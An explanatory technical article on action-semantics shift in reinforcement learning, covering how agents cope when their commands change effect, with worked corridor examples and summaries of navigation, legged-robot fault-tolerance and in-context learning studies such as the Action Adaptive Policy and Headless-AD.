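# When actions change their meaning: action-semantics shift in reinforcement learning and how to test for it

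## What it means for an action to change its meaning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a maze, a table of objects within reach of a robot arm, or an online shop. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions it comes to prefer the actions that lead to high scores. It also learns what its actions do, though usually only implicitly. For example, a trained agent can output "left" to reach a door on its left without separately recording that "left" moves it left.

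An action-semantics shift is a change over time in the effects of an agent's actions. For example, the command "left" starts to move the agent right, or a motor begins to turn twice as far for the same input, while the task stays the same. An agent that keeps relying on the old effects can fail completely, even if it still has the right goal and perceives its surroundings correctly.

### States, rewards and policies

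The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. A state is everything about the current situation that matters for what happens next, such as the agent's cell in a maze. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s' if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function gives a number for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

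A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. In many problems the agent must act on an observation, such as a camera image, without knowing the full state.

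In the textbook version all these parts stay fixed. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this includes the set of available actions, even though robots gain components and shops gain products to recommend. In *Moving Forward by Moving Backward*, Zeng, Weihs and colleagues (2023) described a related "action-stability assumption" in research on robot navigation, which is that an action does the same thing in every trial, apart from a little noise. They gave two examples of how this assumption can fail. On a wet floor, "move ahead" may carry a robot twice as far as expected, and with a broken wheel, the same command may turn it on the spot.

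The assumption matters because of how people use trained agents. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes the common practice as "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, stop updating its parameters, and deploy it. The policy then stays the same while hardware ages, regulations change and seasons pass. This was not a problem for game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, because the rules of Go stay the same, but motors wear out with use.

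### The action interface

Between what a policy outputs and what happens in the world there is nearly always a layer of translation. The policy outputs the number 3, say, and a piece of software turns 3 into "step left". This mapping is the action interface, g_t, with the subscript t because it can differ from one time to another. If the policy outputs a, the machine executes the command g_t(a), and the world responds to that command:

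P_t(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,g_t(a))

The P on the right has no subscript because the physics stay the same and only the mapping from output to command changes. During training we can take g to be the identity, so that the output "left" executes the command "left". An action-semantics shift is then a change in g_t.

The agent experiences only the left-hand side, P_t, so the shift is formally a special case of changed dynamics, but papers classify it in different ways. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines a change in dynamics by the action the agent selects. If the same choice in the same state leads to a different outcome, the dynamics have changed, so swapped controls count as changed dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing how well agents withstand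 disturbances, uses the term "dynamics shift" only if the same executed command has a different result. If something alters the command before it reaches the machine, that is an action shift. Under this definition, swapped controls are an action shift and the dynamics have not changed.

It matters little whether the shift is classified as a kind of changed dynamics. Attri's *ActionShift*, a test of robot arms with hidden control conventions, explicitly declines to call it a formally distinct class of problem. The paper's case for studying it separately rests on an experiment in which a method built to identify hidden physics scored zero on hidden interfaces. But the equation imposes a structure that changed dynamics in general lack, and that structure has practical consequences.

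The agent may be able to undo the change. Suppose g_t is invertible, meaning that every old command still has exactly one output that produces it. Let π be the policy the agent learned before the change. Whenever π picks a command u, the agent now outputs g_t⁻¹(u), the output that currently produces u. The machine then executes the same commands in the same states with the same probabilities as before, so the agent visits the same states and collects the same rewards without relearning anything about the maze, the objects or the goal. The rewards stay the same provided they depend on what happens and not on the label of the output, which rules out a game that deducts points for pressing button 3.

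Robot experiments partly support this. *Right Goal, Wrong Body* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) tested a frozen copy of π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements), on eight simulated tabletop tasks. Rotating the coordinate frame of the model's commands by 90 degrees reduced its success rate to 0.00. A fixed linear correction, estimated from movements unrelated to any task and placed between model and robot, raised it to 0.98. When the robot moved three times as far as commanded, the same kind of correction raised success from 0.15 to 0.94. The model's knowledge of the tasks was therefore intact, but the correction did not fully restore the robot's behaviour. With it, 76 per cent of episodes under rotation and all episodes under tripled movement still involved an unsafe event, such as knocking an object or exceeding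 a speed limit, compared with about 40 per cent on an unaltered robot. By the invertibility argument, an exact inverse would restore the original behaviour fully, but an estimated one can recover task success while leaving the movements less safe.

The agent also has much less to learn, because the map g_t is the same in every state, so what the agent learns about an action in one state holds in all of them. In a corridor of eleven cells with a goal at one end and two commands, left and right, there are only four maps from two outputs to two commands: unchanged, swapped, both left, and both right. By contrast, an arbitrary deterministic change to the corridor's dynamics could send each of the ten non-goal cells, under each of two actions, to any of the eleven cells, which gives 11^20 possibilities, or about 7 × 10^20.

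If the interface disables an action or merges two of them, g_t has no inverse, and there is at least one command that no output from the agent can produce. How much this hurts performance depends on whether the remaining commands can replace the lost one. A robot that turns in steps of 90 degrees and can no longer turn right can turn left three times instead, so every right-hand bend permanently takes two extra turns. An agent in the corridor that can no longer move towards the goal cannot reach it at all.

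Chandak and colleagues proved a bound on this kind of loss. They represent each action as a point in a space where nearby actions have similar effects. Let ρ limit how fast the transition probabilities change with distance in that space, ε be the largest gap between neighbouring available actions, and R_max be the largest possible reward. Then the best policy that uses only the available actions falls short of the best policy with all conceivable actions by at most γρεR_max/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.9 this bound is 90ρεR_max. Since no two policies can differ by more than 20R_max at that discount, the bound is informative only when ρε is below about 0.22, which requires neighbouring available actions to have similar effects. It is therefore more useful for a recommender with thousands of similar products than for a robot with four moves.

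A changed interface can also let the agent perform better than before. Zeng and colleagues argue that if "move ahead" now carries the agent twice as far, the agent should reach the goal in half the time rather than shorten its steps to compensate. Undoing the shift would only return the agent to its old level of performance.

### Kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | Can the agent undo it? |
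|---|---|---|
| Permutation | "Left" and "right" trade places | Yes, by reordering its outputs |
| Sign flip | A positive command to one joint now turns it backwards | Yes, by negating that output |
| Rescaling | A motor turns twice as far for the same input | Yes, by halving the output, if the action comes in degrees |
| Removal | A fault leaves a robot unable to turn right | No, it can only work around the loss |
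| Addition | A shop adds a product that the agent may recommend | Nothing to undo, but the old policy ignores the new option |
| Change of reference frame | "5 cm along x" now follows the gripper's axis and not the table's | Yes, by rotating the command |
| Delay | Each command takes effect 0.4 seconds late | Only by planning ahead |

Permutations, sign flips and rescalings are remappings, which change actions in the same way every time. Random noise on actions, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to be cautious but no new rule to discover.

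Rescaling can leave an agent unable to do some of what it could do before. A weakened motor needs larger inputs to produce the same motion, and once those inputs reach the motor's limit, the agent can no longer produce the strongest motions in the old range. The problem can be worse with discrete actions, because an agent whose only forward command has changed from 25 to 50 centimetres no longer has a command for moving 25.

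*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists the reference frame as one of four conventions that give a policy's outputs their physical meaning, along with scale, timing and update rule. It adds that training and execution must use the same conventions. The update rule determines, for instance, whether 0.1 means "move by 0.1" or "go to position 0.1". If the machine switches from one reading to the other, the resulting movement depends on where the arm already is. g_t(a) then has to become g_t(s,a), though the same rule still applies at every position.

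Delay is even harder to fit into the definition. Chen and colleagues write it as the machine executing a_(t−δ), the output from δ steps ago. The current output has no immediate effect, so the equation above holds only if the state also includes the last δ outputs. To undo a delay, the agent must output now the command it will want δ steps from now, which requires predicting where it will be. In Siddique and colleagues' tests, success fell to 0.16 under a delay of 400 milliseconds, or eight control steps. The linear correction that had worked for the rotated robot lowered it further, to 0.07. A method that used a learned model of the robot to predict its motion and re-time the commands reached 0.90.

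### Changed effects and changed names

In all the examples so far, the action keeps its name and its effect changes. The name can also change while the effect stays the same, mostly for agents built on language models, which choose an action by writing its name. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a test that replaces the action names with synonyms or meaningless symbols and leaves the actions' effects, their written descriptions, the tasks and the observations unchanged. An agent that had learned what the actions do, or that read the descriptions, should behave much as before.

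Some agents fail when their actions are renamed, even if the effects stay the same. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) tested a language-model agent, AgentLM-7B, on WebShop, a simulated shopping site with two actions, "search" and "click". Replacing these names with "find" and "press" cut the agent's reward from 78.9 to 5.5. This is not an action-semantics shift, because no effect changed. The agent's behaviour depended on the two original words. The paper also swapped the two names, so that "search" clicked and "click" searched. This is a permutation in the sense of the table above, and the reward fell to zero. It was still zero after extra training that had raised the reward under synonyms to 76.0. This is only one model on one site, but it suggests that an agent that tolerates new names may not tolerate new effects.

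For an agent that outputs only numbers, swapping the labels on two buttons is equivalent to swapping the wires behind them. In either case, button 1 now does what button 2 did, and the map g_t is the same.

### Three questions about any shift

Two agents that have both "adapted to changed actions" can have done quite different things. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents with frozen policies that adapt by conditioning on a record of their recent experience. It lists action-semantics shift among the problems that stationary benchmarks, in which rewards, dynamics and action meanings never change, tend to miss, and it proposes a test protocol. The survey describes a shift by what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how directly the agent can observe it. This description is useful well beyond in-context reinforcement learning.

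The table classifies changes by what changes, but they also differ in timing. A software update that reorders a robot's motor channels is an abrupt change, a motor wearing out is a gradual one, and alternating between two grippers is a recurring one. The agent should use its memory differently in each case. After an abrupt change, it should stop relying on its records of what each action did, because they were correct when made but are now misleading (stale context, for short). With gradual wear, recent records are still a fair guide. With the two grippers, the agent should keep its old records because they will be correct again when the robot switches back to the earlier gripper.

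Changes also differ in whether the agent is already running when they happen. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish a difference between training and deployment from a change during ongoing interaction. An agent that starts afresh with its buttons already swapped has to discover what they do. If the swap happens partway through its life, the agent has to discover this while its memory still records what the buttons used to do. This within-lifetime shift is the harder test for an agent that adapts through its record of past experience.

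The agent may or may not be told that its actions have changed meaning. Run and Ding label a sudden, announced remapping "action/abrupt/explicit". They caution that success under such conditions mostly shows that an agent can use a notice, and is little evidence that it could have worked out the change itself. Without a notice, a changed interface is unusually hard to detect in advance. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) contrasts it with a moved camera, which alters every image from the first onward. A changed interface leaves the first image unchanged, so the agent can detect the change only from the results of its opening moves.

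### Left and right swapped in a corridor

For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10. Its goal is cell 10, and each action moves it one cell left or right. It has learned to output "right" every time, which gets it to the goal in 5 steps. Then someone swaps the effects of "left" and "right" without telling the agent.

The old policy never arrives. It outputs "right", moves left, reaches cell 0 after 5 steps and pushes against the wall forever.

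An agent that picks its actions by coin toss does reach cell 10, because it is equally likely to move left or right whether or not the actions are swapped. Suppose that it stays put when it hits the wall. From cell 0 it needs 2 steps on average to reach cell 1, since half of its attempts fail. From cell 1 it needs 4 steps on average to reach cell 2, because half of its attempts take it back to cell 0, and it must then return to cell 1 before trying again. In general, getting from cell k to cell k+1 takes 2(k+1) steps on average, so getting from cell 5 to cell 10 takes an average of 12 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 20 = 80 steps.

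An agent that learns from its first step needs 7 steps. It outputs "right", lands in cell 4, infers that the actions have been swapped, and outputs "left" six times. An oracle, meaning an agent that knows the current interface from the start, needs 5. Not knowing about the swap therefore adds two steps, one in the wrong direction and one to make up for it, regardless of the corridor's length. With cells 0 to 100 and a start at 50, the oracle needs 50 steps, the inferring agent 52 and the random walk 7,550.

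That first step worked as a probe, an action that reveals what the agent's actions now do. The probe does little harm in this corridor because the agent can walk back. If cell 4 were the top of a staircase, the agent would learn the same fact but fall, and it could not use what it had learned.

The inference also assumes that only the interface can have changed. Wibowo and colleagues discuss a mirrored camera, which could mislead the agent in the corridor. Suppose the controls work normally but the camera image is reversed, so that cell 6 looks like cell 4. The agent in cell 5 outputs "right", moves to cell 6, and sees itself in cell 4, exactly as it would with swapped controls. If it concludes that the controls are swapped and starts to output "left", every later image will fit that conclusion. It will see itself pass through cells 5, 6 and 7 and finally arrive at 10, when it is actually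 in cell 0 and the missing reward is the only sign of the mistake.

As actions are added, the number of possible interfaces grows much faster than the number of probes needed to tell them apart. Four actions can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If each action has a fixed effect and the agent can tell the four effects apart, three trials are enough. Each trial shows the effect of one output, and after three the last output must have the remaining effect. Two trials are not always enough, because they have at most 4 × 3 = 12 different results and there are 24 orders to separate. Ten actions have 3,628,800 orders, but nine trials are enough to identify the right one. The agent can often stop sooner, because it needs to find only the actions its route requires.

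This arithmetic holds only if the agent knows that the change is a permutation. If some actions may do nothing, or two may do the same thing, the agent can't infer what the last output does by elimination and has to try it too. If there is noise, the agent also has to repeat trials. Zeng and colleagues observe that a trial can mislead even without noise, since an agent that tries "move ahead" while facing a wall may conclude that the action does nothing. Their agent therefore keeps a memory for each action and revises it with every use.

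## Navigation when a movement command goes further or fails

Zeng and colleagues (2023) built the agent that keeps a memory for each action, the Action Adaptive Policy, for robots that find their way around homes. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a benchmark that exposes navigation agents to degraded camera images and altered movement. Zeng and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents do much worse when their actions stop having the effects they had in training. They studied whether an agent can work out the new effects as it goes, without further training.

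### The simulated homes and the altered commands

The agent operates in RoboTHOR, a simulator with 75 indoor scenes modelled on real ones, and receives a colour image from its own position. In point navigation, it has to reach a coordinate, using simulated GPS and compass readings that give the distance and direction. In object navigation, it gets only a type of object, such as a chair, and has to find one. The agent succeeds if it issues the command "End" when it is within 20 cm of the coordinate, or within a metre of the object with the object in view.

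Apart from "End" there are 15 commands: forward moves of 5, 15 and 25 cm, and turns by each multiple of 30 degrees, including a turn of zero. At the start of an episode the simulator picks one offset for all the moves, d_m, and another for all the turns, d_r:

distance moved = d + d_m + noise

angle turned = θ + d_r + noise

The offsets are at most 5 cm and 15 degrees in either direction during training, but go up to 40 cm and 180 degrees in testing. With the movement offset d_m at −10 cm, the command to move 5 cm forward takes the agent 5 cm backward. With d_m at 40 cm, its shortest step is 45 cm, which makes it hard to stop within 20 cm of a target. A turn offset of 90 degrees permutes the turn commands. "Turn 30" turns the agent by 120 degrees, and each of the twelve original turns is still available under another command.

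### How the policy chooses by impact

A standard policy network condenses what the agent has seen into a list of numbers, b, and scores command i by multiplying b by a list of weights, w_i, that belongs to that command. Training therefore builds the effect of command 7 into w_7, and the network has no way to revise it afterwards. The Action Adaptive Policy has no weights that belong to a particular movement command. After each action it does the following:

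1. An image network processes the views from before and after the action. The policy combines the results with the goal into a description of what changed.
2. The policy looks up its memory for the command it has just used. The command's number serves only for this lookup.
3. A recurrent network, which updates a stored summary as new data arrive, combines the memory with the new description. The result is a list of 128 numbers, the command's impact embedding. One recurrent network serves all the commands, so it cannot learn a special rule for command 7.
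4. A transformer, a network that relates each item in a set to all the others, takes the embeddings together with b and gives each command a score. It gets no information about the order of the commands, so shuffling them only shuffles the scores. The agent then picks a command at random, with higher-scoring commands more likely.

The "End" command keeps a fixed embedding because it does not involve the motors. All other commands start each episode with identical embeddings, so the agent cannot yet distinguish those that move it from those that turn it.

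The training has two objectives. The first is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, which rewards progress towards the target. The second penalises the squared error of a small additional network that predicts, from each embedding, how the agent's position and heading will change. The simulator supplies the true changes. This second objective pushes the embeddings to encode what the commands do. At test time the policy is frozen and receives no rewards, and only its memories change.

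### Success with small and large offsets

Zeng and colleagues compared the policy with four others, all of which score commands with fixed weights. EmbCLIP has a recurrent memory of the episode but no separate record for each command. RMA, a method from legged robotics, learns a code for the offsets during training, then estimates it from the agent's last 16 states. Meta-RL keeps adjusting its weights during the test, every 20 steps, based on how well it predicts its movements. The model-based agent predicts what each command will do and turns the predictions into embeddings.

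With offsets from the training range, these four succeed in nearly all point-navigation episodes and about 46 per cent of object-navigation episodes. Their success falls sharply as the offsets grow. The Action Adaptive Policy performs about equally well at every turn offset and declines only when moves become very long, as with the 40 cm offset.

This is probably because the large turn offsets produce no unfamiliar turns. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the twelve training turns are spaced 30 degrees apart and each varies by up to 15 degrees either way, so together they cover the whole circle. The agent has already experienced every test turn under a different command. The training moves, however, cover only 0 to 30 cm. An offset of 20 cm changes the three moves to 25, 35 and 45 cm, only one of which is in that range, and an offset of 40 cm puts all three outside it. The experiment is therefore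 good evidence that the policy can handle familiar effects under new commands, but much weaker evidence that it can handle new effects.

Starting without assumptions also puts the Action Adaptive Policy at a disadvantage when turn offsets are small. The other agents take shorter routes because what they learned in training is still roughly right, while this policy first has to try out its commands. In principle it could learn faster. All turns share one offset and all moves share another, so an agent given this rule and the original meanings could work out every command from one turn and one move, apart from noise. The Action Adaptive Policy has discarded the original meanings and has to learn each command individually. RMA comes closest to using this shared structure, but it learned its code only from small offsets.

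Two ablations, each removing one of the policy's two new parts, suggest that it needs both. The policy did poorly when it had the embeddings but used the usual fixed weights for scoring. When it had the transformer but used a fixed embedding for each command, it matched the full policy at turn offsets of 15 and 30 degrees but fell behind at larger ones.

The results also hold without camera images. Zeng and colleagues trained agents in a simple two-dimensional world, where the agents received positions and velocities as numbers and their commands were pushes in four directions. They rotated the pushes by up to 90 degrees in training and by larger angles in testing. At 180 degrees, where each push goes the opposite way, the Action Adaptive Policy still did well and the best alternatives never succeeded.

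### Commands that stop working

In another test, five turn commands in one direction (30 to 150 degrees) had no effect. No agent had trained with disabled commands. The table gives results with left turns disabled, followed by results with right turns disabled.

| Agent | Success, point navigation | Success, object navigation | Uses of disabled commands per point-navigation episode |
|---|---|---|---|
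| Action Adaptive Policy | 96.0% / 98.0% | 31.2% / 38.8% | 27.8 / 15.7 |
| Meta-RL | 29.2% / 28.6% | 18.7% / 26.2% | 83.1 / 85.2 |
| Model-based | 21.5% / 14.0% | 19.2% / 9.9% | 89.4 / 96.1 |
| RMA | 12.5% / 12.8% | 9.3% / 24.2% | 94.4 / 95.2 |
| EmbCLIP | 11.8% / 13.0% | 12.8% / 23.8% | 93.9 / 93.3 |

The action-impact encoder (steps 1 to 3 above) detects a disabled command. If the agent outputs "turn right 60" and the view stays the same, the embedding for that command comes to represent no change, and the transformer can favour a command that does something useful. Zeng and colleagues explain the result this way, and the explanation fits the design, but their ablations covered only the offsets, not the disabled commands. The agent had also encountered commands that do almost nothing, since one of its twelve turns was zero degrees.

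The agent often repeats disabled commands, although according to the paper's introduction it quickly avoids using them more than once. In point navigation, it avoided repeating any disabled command in only 12.5 per cent of episodes without left turns and 18.4 per cent without right turns. Five trials would be enough to find all five disabled commands, but the agent used them about 28 times on average without left turns and 16 times without right turns. The other agents did far worse, using them more than 80 times.

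Two features of this test affect how to interpret the success rates. Every forward move was also 20 cm too long, an offset outside the training range, so the missing turns may not be the only reason the other agents failed. The agent could also still face any direction, because the 180-degree turn still worked. To turn right by 30 degrees, it could turn by 180 and then left by 150, which takes only one extra command.

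### Twenty runs on a real robot

The physical test used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a real room. Zeng's doctoral thesis, *Visual Forecasting for Interactive Embodied Agent* (2023), reports that the robot had 150 steps to find an apple or a chair from one of two starting points. The researchers used software to add offsets to its low-level commands, in five combinations that included one with no offset. The two targets, two starting points and five combinations gave 20 episodes for each policy. The Action Adaptive Policy succeeded in 65 per cent of them, EmbCLIP trained with small offsets in 30 per cent, and EmbCLIP trained without offsets in 25 per cent.

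This is 13 successes against 6 and 5. If the first two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 6 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). Zeng argues that a firm conclusion needs a larger study, with more objects, offsets and starting points. The robot was also in good working order, so the test shows that the method can cope with real images and movement noise, but not whether it can cope with a broken wheel.

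### What happens if the change comes mid-episode

In all these experiments, the offsets and faults stay the same throughout an episode, and the agent's memories of its commands start empty. The study therefore does not test a within-lifetime shift. If a wheel jammed when the robot was halfway to the kitchen, the memory for "move 25 cm" would already reflect many successful moves, and the recurrent network would have to override that memory, which it was not trained to do.

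The agent can also see the effect of each command in the next image. With a delay of one step, the result of a turn would appear after the following command, and the policy would store it in the wrong memory. Noisy observations may be less of a problem. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) tested a door-opening policy that adapts to the observed outcomes of its actions. When the policy had to estimate how points in the scene had moved, instead of getting the true motion from the simulator, its success rate after five adaptation steps was 0.96 rather than 0.97, and successful attempts took an average of 14.9 steps instead of 12.8.

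### Later work on weak motors and damaged legs

Recent navigation models can still fail when a command moves the robot further than expected. *NavWAM* (2026) presents a model that predicts the images a robot will see and acts on those predictions. In one real-world run, the robot turned further left than predicted, probably because of wheel friction. The model's next predictions did not match the robot's true position, and the robot drifted off course and collided.

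Much of the recent work on failed actuators studies legged robots, and some of it includes changes in the middle of a run. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The policy is frozen after training and adapts through a long memory, which it keeps when the robot falls over and starts again. A six-layer version can draw on up to 896 time steps, or about 18 seconds.

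While a four-legged robot was rolling on wheels, the researchers locked the wheels in software. The robot switched to walking, then went back to rolling when they unlocked the wheels. The Action Adaptive Policy was never tested on this sequence, a within-lifetime shift followed by a return to the old interface. In another run, the researchers locked a knee, and the robot was walking on its other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. A robot made to walk on two legs without ankle motors fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt.

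Liu and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations. They also did not compare the robot whose wheels locked mid-run with one that started with locked wheels. That comparison would have shown whether the robot's memory of rolling slowed it down. Their measured results are for undamaged robots that were not used in training. On ten of these in simulation, the policy scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, compared with 0.37 for a policy with a simpler recurrent memory.

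Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, estimate the fault explicitly. Each joint has a health value h between 0 and 1 and executes h times the command, so a fractional value rescales the command and 0 disables the joint. A network estimates each joint's health from the last ten steps and passes the values to the policy, which can then shift work to the healthier joints.

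On flat ground, a simulated Go2 four-legged robot averaged a return of 36.1 with this method. A policy trained on the same faults but without the health estimates averaged 18.2, and one with no special preparation averaged 12.4. Training on faults alone therefore helped much less than combining it with an estimate of the current fault. Part of the gain may come simply from access to recent history, which the estimator uses. But the details of the estimate also matter, since a version with a single health value for the whole robot reached only 82.3 per cent of the full method's performance.

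Most of these simulated faults lasted for a whole episode, and Zhang and colleagues leave real hardware and faults that vary over time to future work. They show one run in which five joints weakened after 1.5 seconds and the robot kept walking. Basing the estimate on only ten steps helps when a fault starts mid-episode, because evidence from before the fault is soon dropped, but a short history also contains less information. Liu and colleagues argue that a few hundred milliseconds are too little to adapt to an unfamiliar body.

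A policy trained on one kind of fault can sometimes handle another. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes a controller for a legged robot with an arm. The controller was trained on weakened motors and tested in simulation with one calf joint locked. The robot stayed up in 84.1 per cent of episodes with the full controller, 64.3 per cent without its fault estimator, and 32.4 per cent with an existing controller.

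Some methods have also been tested on hardware. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) studied motors that lose power on a 68 kg four-legged robot, which is too heavy to catch itself with the rapid steps that smaller robots use. Their policy therefore also chooses how fast to cycle through its gait, and they tested it on the real robot on flat ground. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) instead searches for a new gait after the damage, using a model of the robot's dynamics. The search first stabilises the body and then improves the gait, and the paper includes tests on a physical six-legged robot.

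*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) tests adaptation to damage that occurs mid-run. At a set time, a simulated six-legged robot loses all or part of a leg, or a leg's joints lock, and the simulator does not reset the robot's position or speed. The score combines forward speed, sideways drift, work per distance and stability, each relative to an intact robot on ground with the same friction. A low score can therefore mean either that the robot adapted badly or that no gait would have worked well with the remaining legs. Distinguishing between these would require a comparison with the damaged robot's best possible gait.

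## Sequence models given the same actions in a new order

Zeng and colleagues gave their navigation agent a separate memory for each command. Much of in-context reinforcement learning uses a simpler design, in which the agent keeps one long record of its observations, actions and rewards. A sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a series, takes this record as input and picks the next action. If someone reorders the actions, the record soon contains enough evidence to work out the new order, because it shows what happened after each action, but some of these models still fail to use that evidence.

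### Learning from another agent's learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate the way another agent learns. Their method, Algorithm Distillation, works as follows:

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm learns many tasks separately. The researchers save its observations, actions and rewards, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. Each such record is a learning history.
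2. A transformer learns to predict the next action at every point in these histories.
3. The researchers freeze the transformer and put it in a new task with an empty record. It picks an action, and the result joins the record that it reads before picking the next one.

The training in step 2 minimises

L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_(t−1), o_t)

Here n runs over the tasks and t over the time steps. a_t is the action the original algorithm took, h_(t−1) is the history before it, and o_t is the current observation. The loss is low if the transformer gives a high probability to the actions in the histories.

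Actions in a learning history get better over time, so a transformer that predicts them well has to predict actions that are slightly better than those in its context. When the context contains the transformer's own past actions, the same tendency makes its behaviour improve. The context has to span several episodes, because a single episode shows little or no learning. A version trained only on expert behaviour, which contains no learning, did poorly in Laskin and colleagues' tests.

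One of their test environments was Darkroom, a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent knows its own coordinates and can step in four directions or stay put. It has to search for the goal at first, but in later episodes it can go straight there. The goal's location differs between tasks, but the command for "up" moves the agent up in all of them.

### How an output position acquires a fixed meaning

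Like the standard policy networks in the navigation tests, the transformer condenses its record into a list of numbers, z, and its last layer scores each action i with a separate list of weights, w_i. A network with 50 lists of weights can choose among only 50 actions, so a larger action set requires a new last layer and new training.

Here too, training can build an action's effect into its weights. If action 1 is "up" in every training history, the simplest solution is for z to encode "go up now" and for w_1 to respond to that.

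The architecture doesn't force this. Since z depends on the whole record, it could encode the rule "choose whichever action last moved the agent up", and the weights could convert that into the right action number. Algorithm Distillation does something similar in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among arms that pay out at different unknown rates. A bandit has no states, so an arm's payout is its only effect, and moving the good payouts to other arms amounts to renumbering the arms. Laskin and colleagues trained on bandits in which the odd-numbered arms usually paid better, then tested on bandits that favoured the even-numbered ones. Algorithm Distillation performed better in this test than RL², an earlier method that also learns to adapt through memory. However, the best arm varied between the bandit training tasks, so the model had to use its record, whereas in Darkroom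 it could rely on the action numbers.

### Five action sets in Darkroom

Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, tested what happens when those numbers stop being reliable. They built a version of Darkroom in which each action is a sequence of three moves, such as "up, up, left". With five possible moves, there are 5³ = 125 actions. They randomly assigned 50 to training and 75 to testing, and also tested the models on goals absent from training. The training histories came from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state.

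| Action set | Number of actions | Algorithm Distillation | Headless-AD, their new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training actions | 50 | High success | High success |
| Training actions in a new order | 50 | Success falls | Success maintained |
| Unseen actions in place of the old ones | 50 | Success falls | Success maintained |
| All the unseen actions | 75 | Needs retraining | Success maintained |
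| Training and unseen actions together | 125 | Needs retraining | Success maintained |

Headless-AD had a success rate of 0.87 ± 0.03, averaged over the action sets and five training runs with different random seeds. The paper shows Algorithm Distillation's success rates in a bar chart without printed values. On the two larger action sets, Headless-AD also did better than versions of Algorithm Distillation retrained for those sets.

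Sinii and colleagues tried reordering the actions during training as well, so that the model couldn't rely on the actions' numbers. With the same histories and architecture, success on reordered actions was slightly lower than after ordinary training.

This is surprising, since the model could in principle have learned to look up each action's effect in its record. The lookup may be hard to learn with this output layer. The network represents action 7 one way when it reads the record and another way, through w_7, when it chooses an action. To reuse an action that worked, it has to learn a separate link between the two representations for each of the 50 actions. The training settings may also have contributed, since Sinii and colleagues kept the rest of the training procedure unchanged and remark elsewhere that Algorithm Distillation is particularly sensitive to such settings. The result is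 therefore good evidence that reordering the training data is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence that no model with an ordinary output layer could learn to handle new orders.

### Headless-AD

Headless-AD removes the model's last layer, the "head", and represents each action by a random vector that is redrawn for every batch of training data. The vectors have length one and are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. These vectors replace the action numbers in the record the model reads. Since a vector that stood for "up, up, left" in one batch may stand for "down" in the next, the model can learn that vector's meaning only from the record.

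The model's output is also a vector, â. The software compares â with the vectors of the available actions and either executes the closest match or picks at random, with closer matches more likely. The model can reuse an action that worked before by copying that action's vector from the record to the output, which is the same operation for every action.

The training loss is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which rewards the model for an output close to the right action's vector and far from the others:

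L = −E[ log ( exp(â·a⁺/τ) / Σ_(a∈A) exp(â·a/τ) ) ]

Here a⁺ is the vector of the action in the training history, A is the set of available actions, and E is the average over the training data. The dot product â·a measures similarity, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates more similar vectors from less similar ones. The fraction is the probability of the correct action, so the loss has the same form as in Algorithm Distillation, with similarities in place of the scores from the last layer.

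Because the vectors are random, the model cannot infer the vector of an action it has not yet tried. Sinii and colleagues therefore put the vectors of all available actions at the start of the model's input. This prompt shows which actions exist but not what they do.

### Renumbering three actions

Suppose an agent has three actions. In training, action 1 moves it left, action 2 leaves it in place and action 3 moves it right. Then someone renumbers them, so that action 1 moves it right, action 2 moves it left and action 3 leaves it in place. An Algorithm Distillation model that has learned the old numbers chooses action 3 to go right, but stays in place instead.

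Headless-AD receives three vectors, for example p = (1, 0, 0) for action 1, q = (0, 1, 0) for action 2 and r = (0, 0, 1) for action 3. Under the old numbering, its record soon shows that p came before a move left and r before a move right. To go right, it outputs a vector close to r, such as (0.1, 0, 0.9). The dot products with p, q and r are 0.1, 0 and 0.9, so action 3 is the best match. The fraction in the loss gives action 3 a probability of 0.54 when τ = 1 and more than 0.999 when τ = 0.1.

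Under the new numbering, p comes before a move right in the record, and q comes before a move left. The model now outputs a vector close to p, such as (0.9, 0.1, 0), which best matches action 1. In both cases it has copied the vector that came before a move right.

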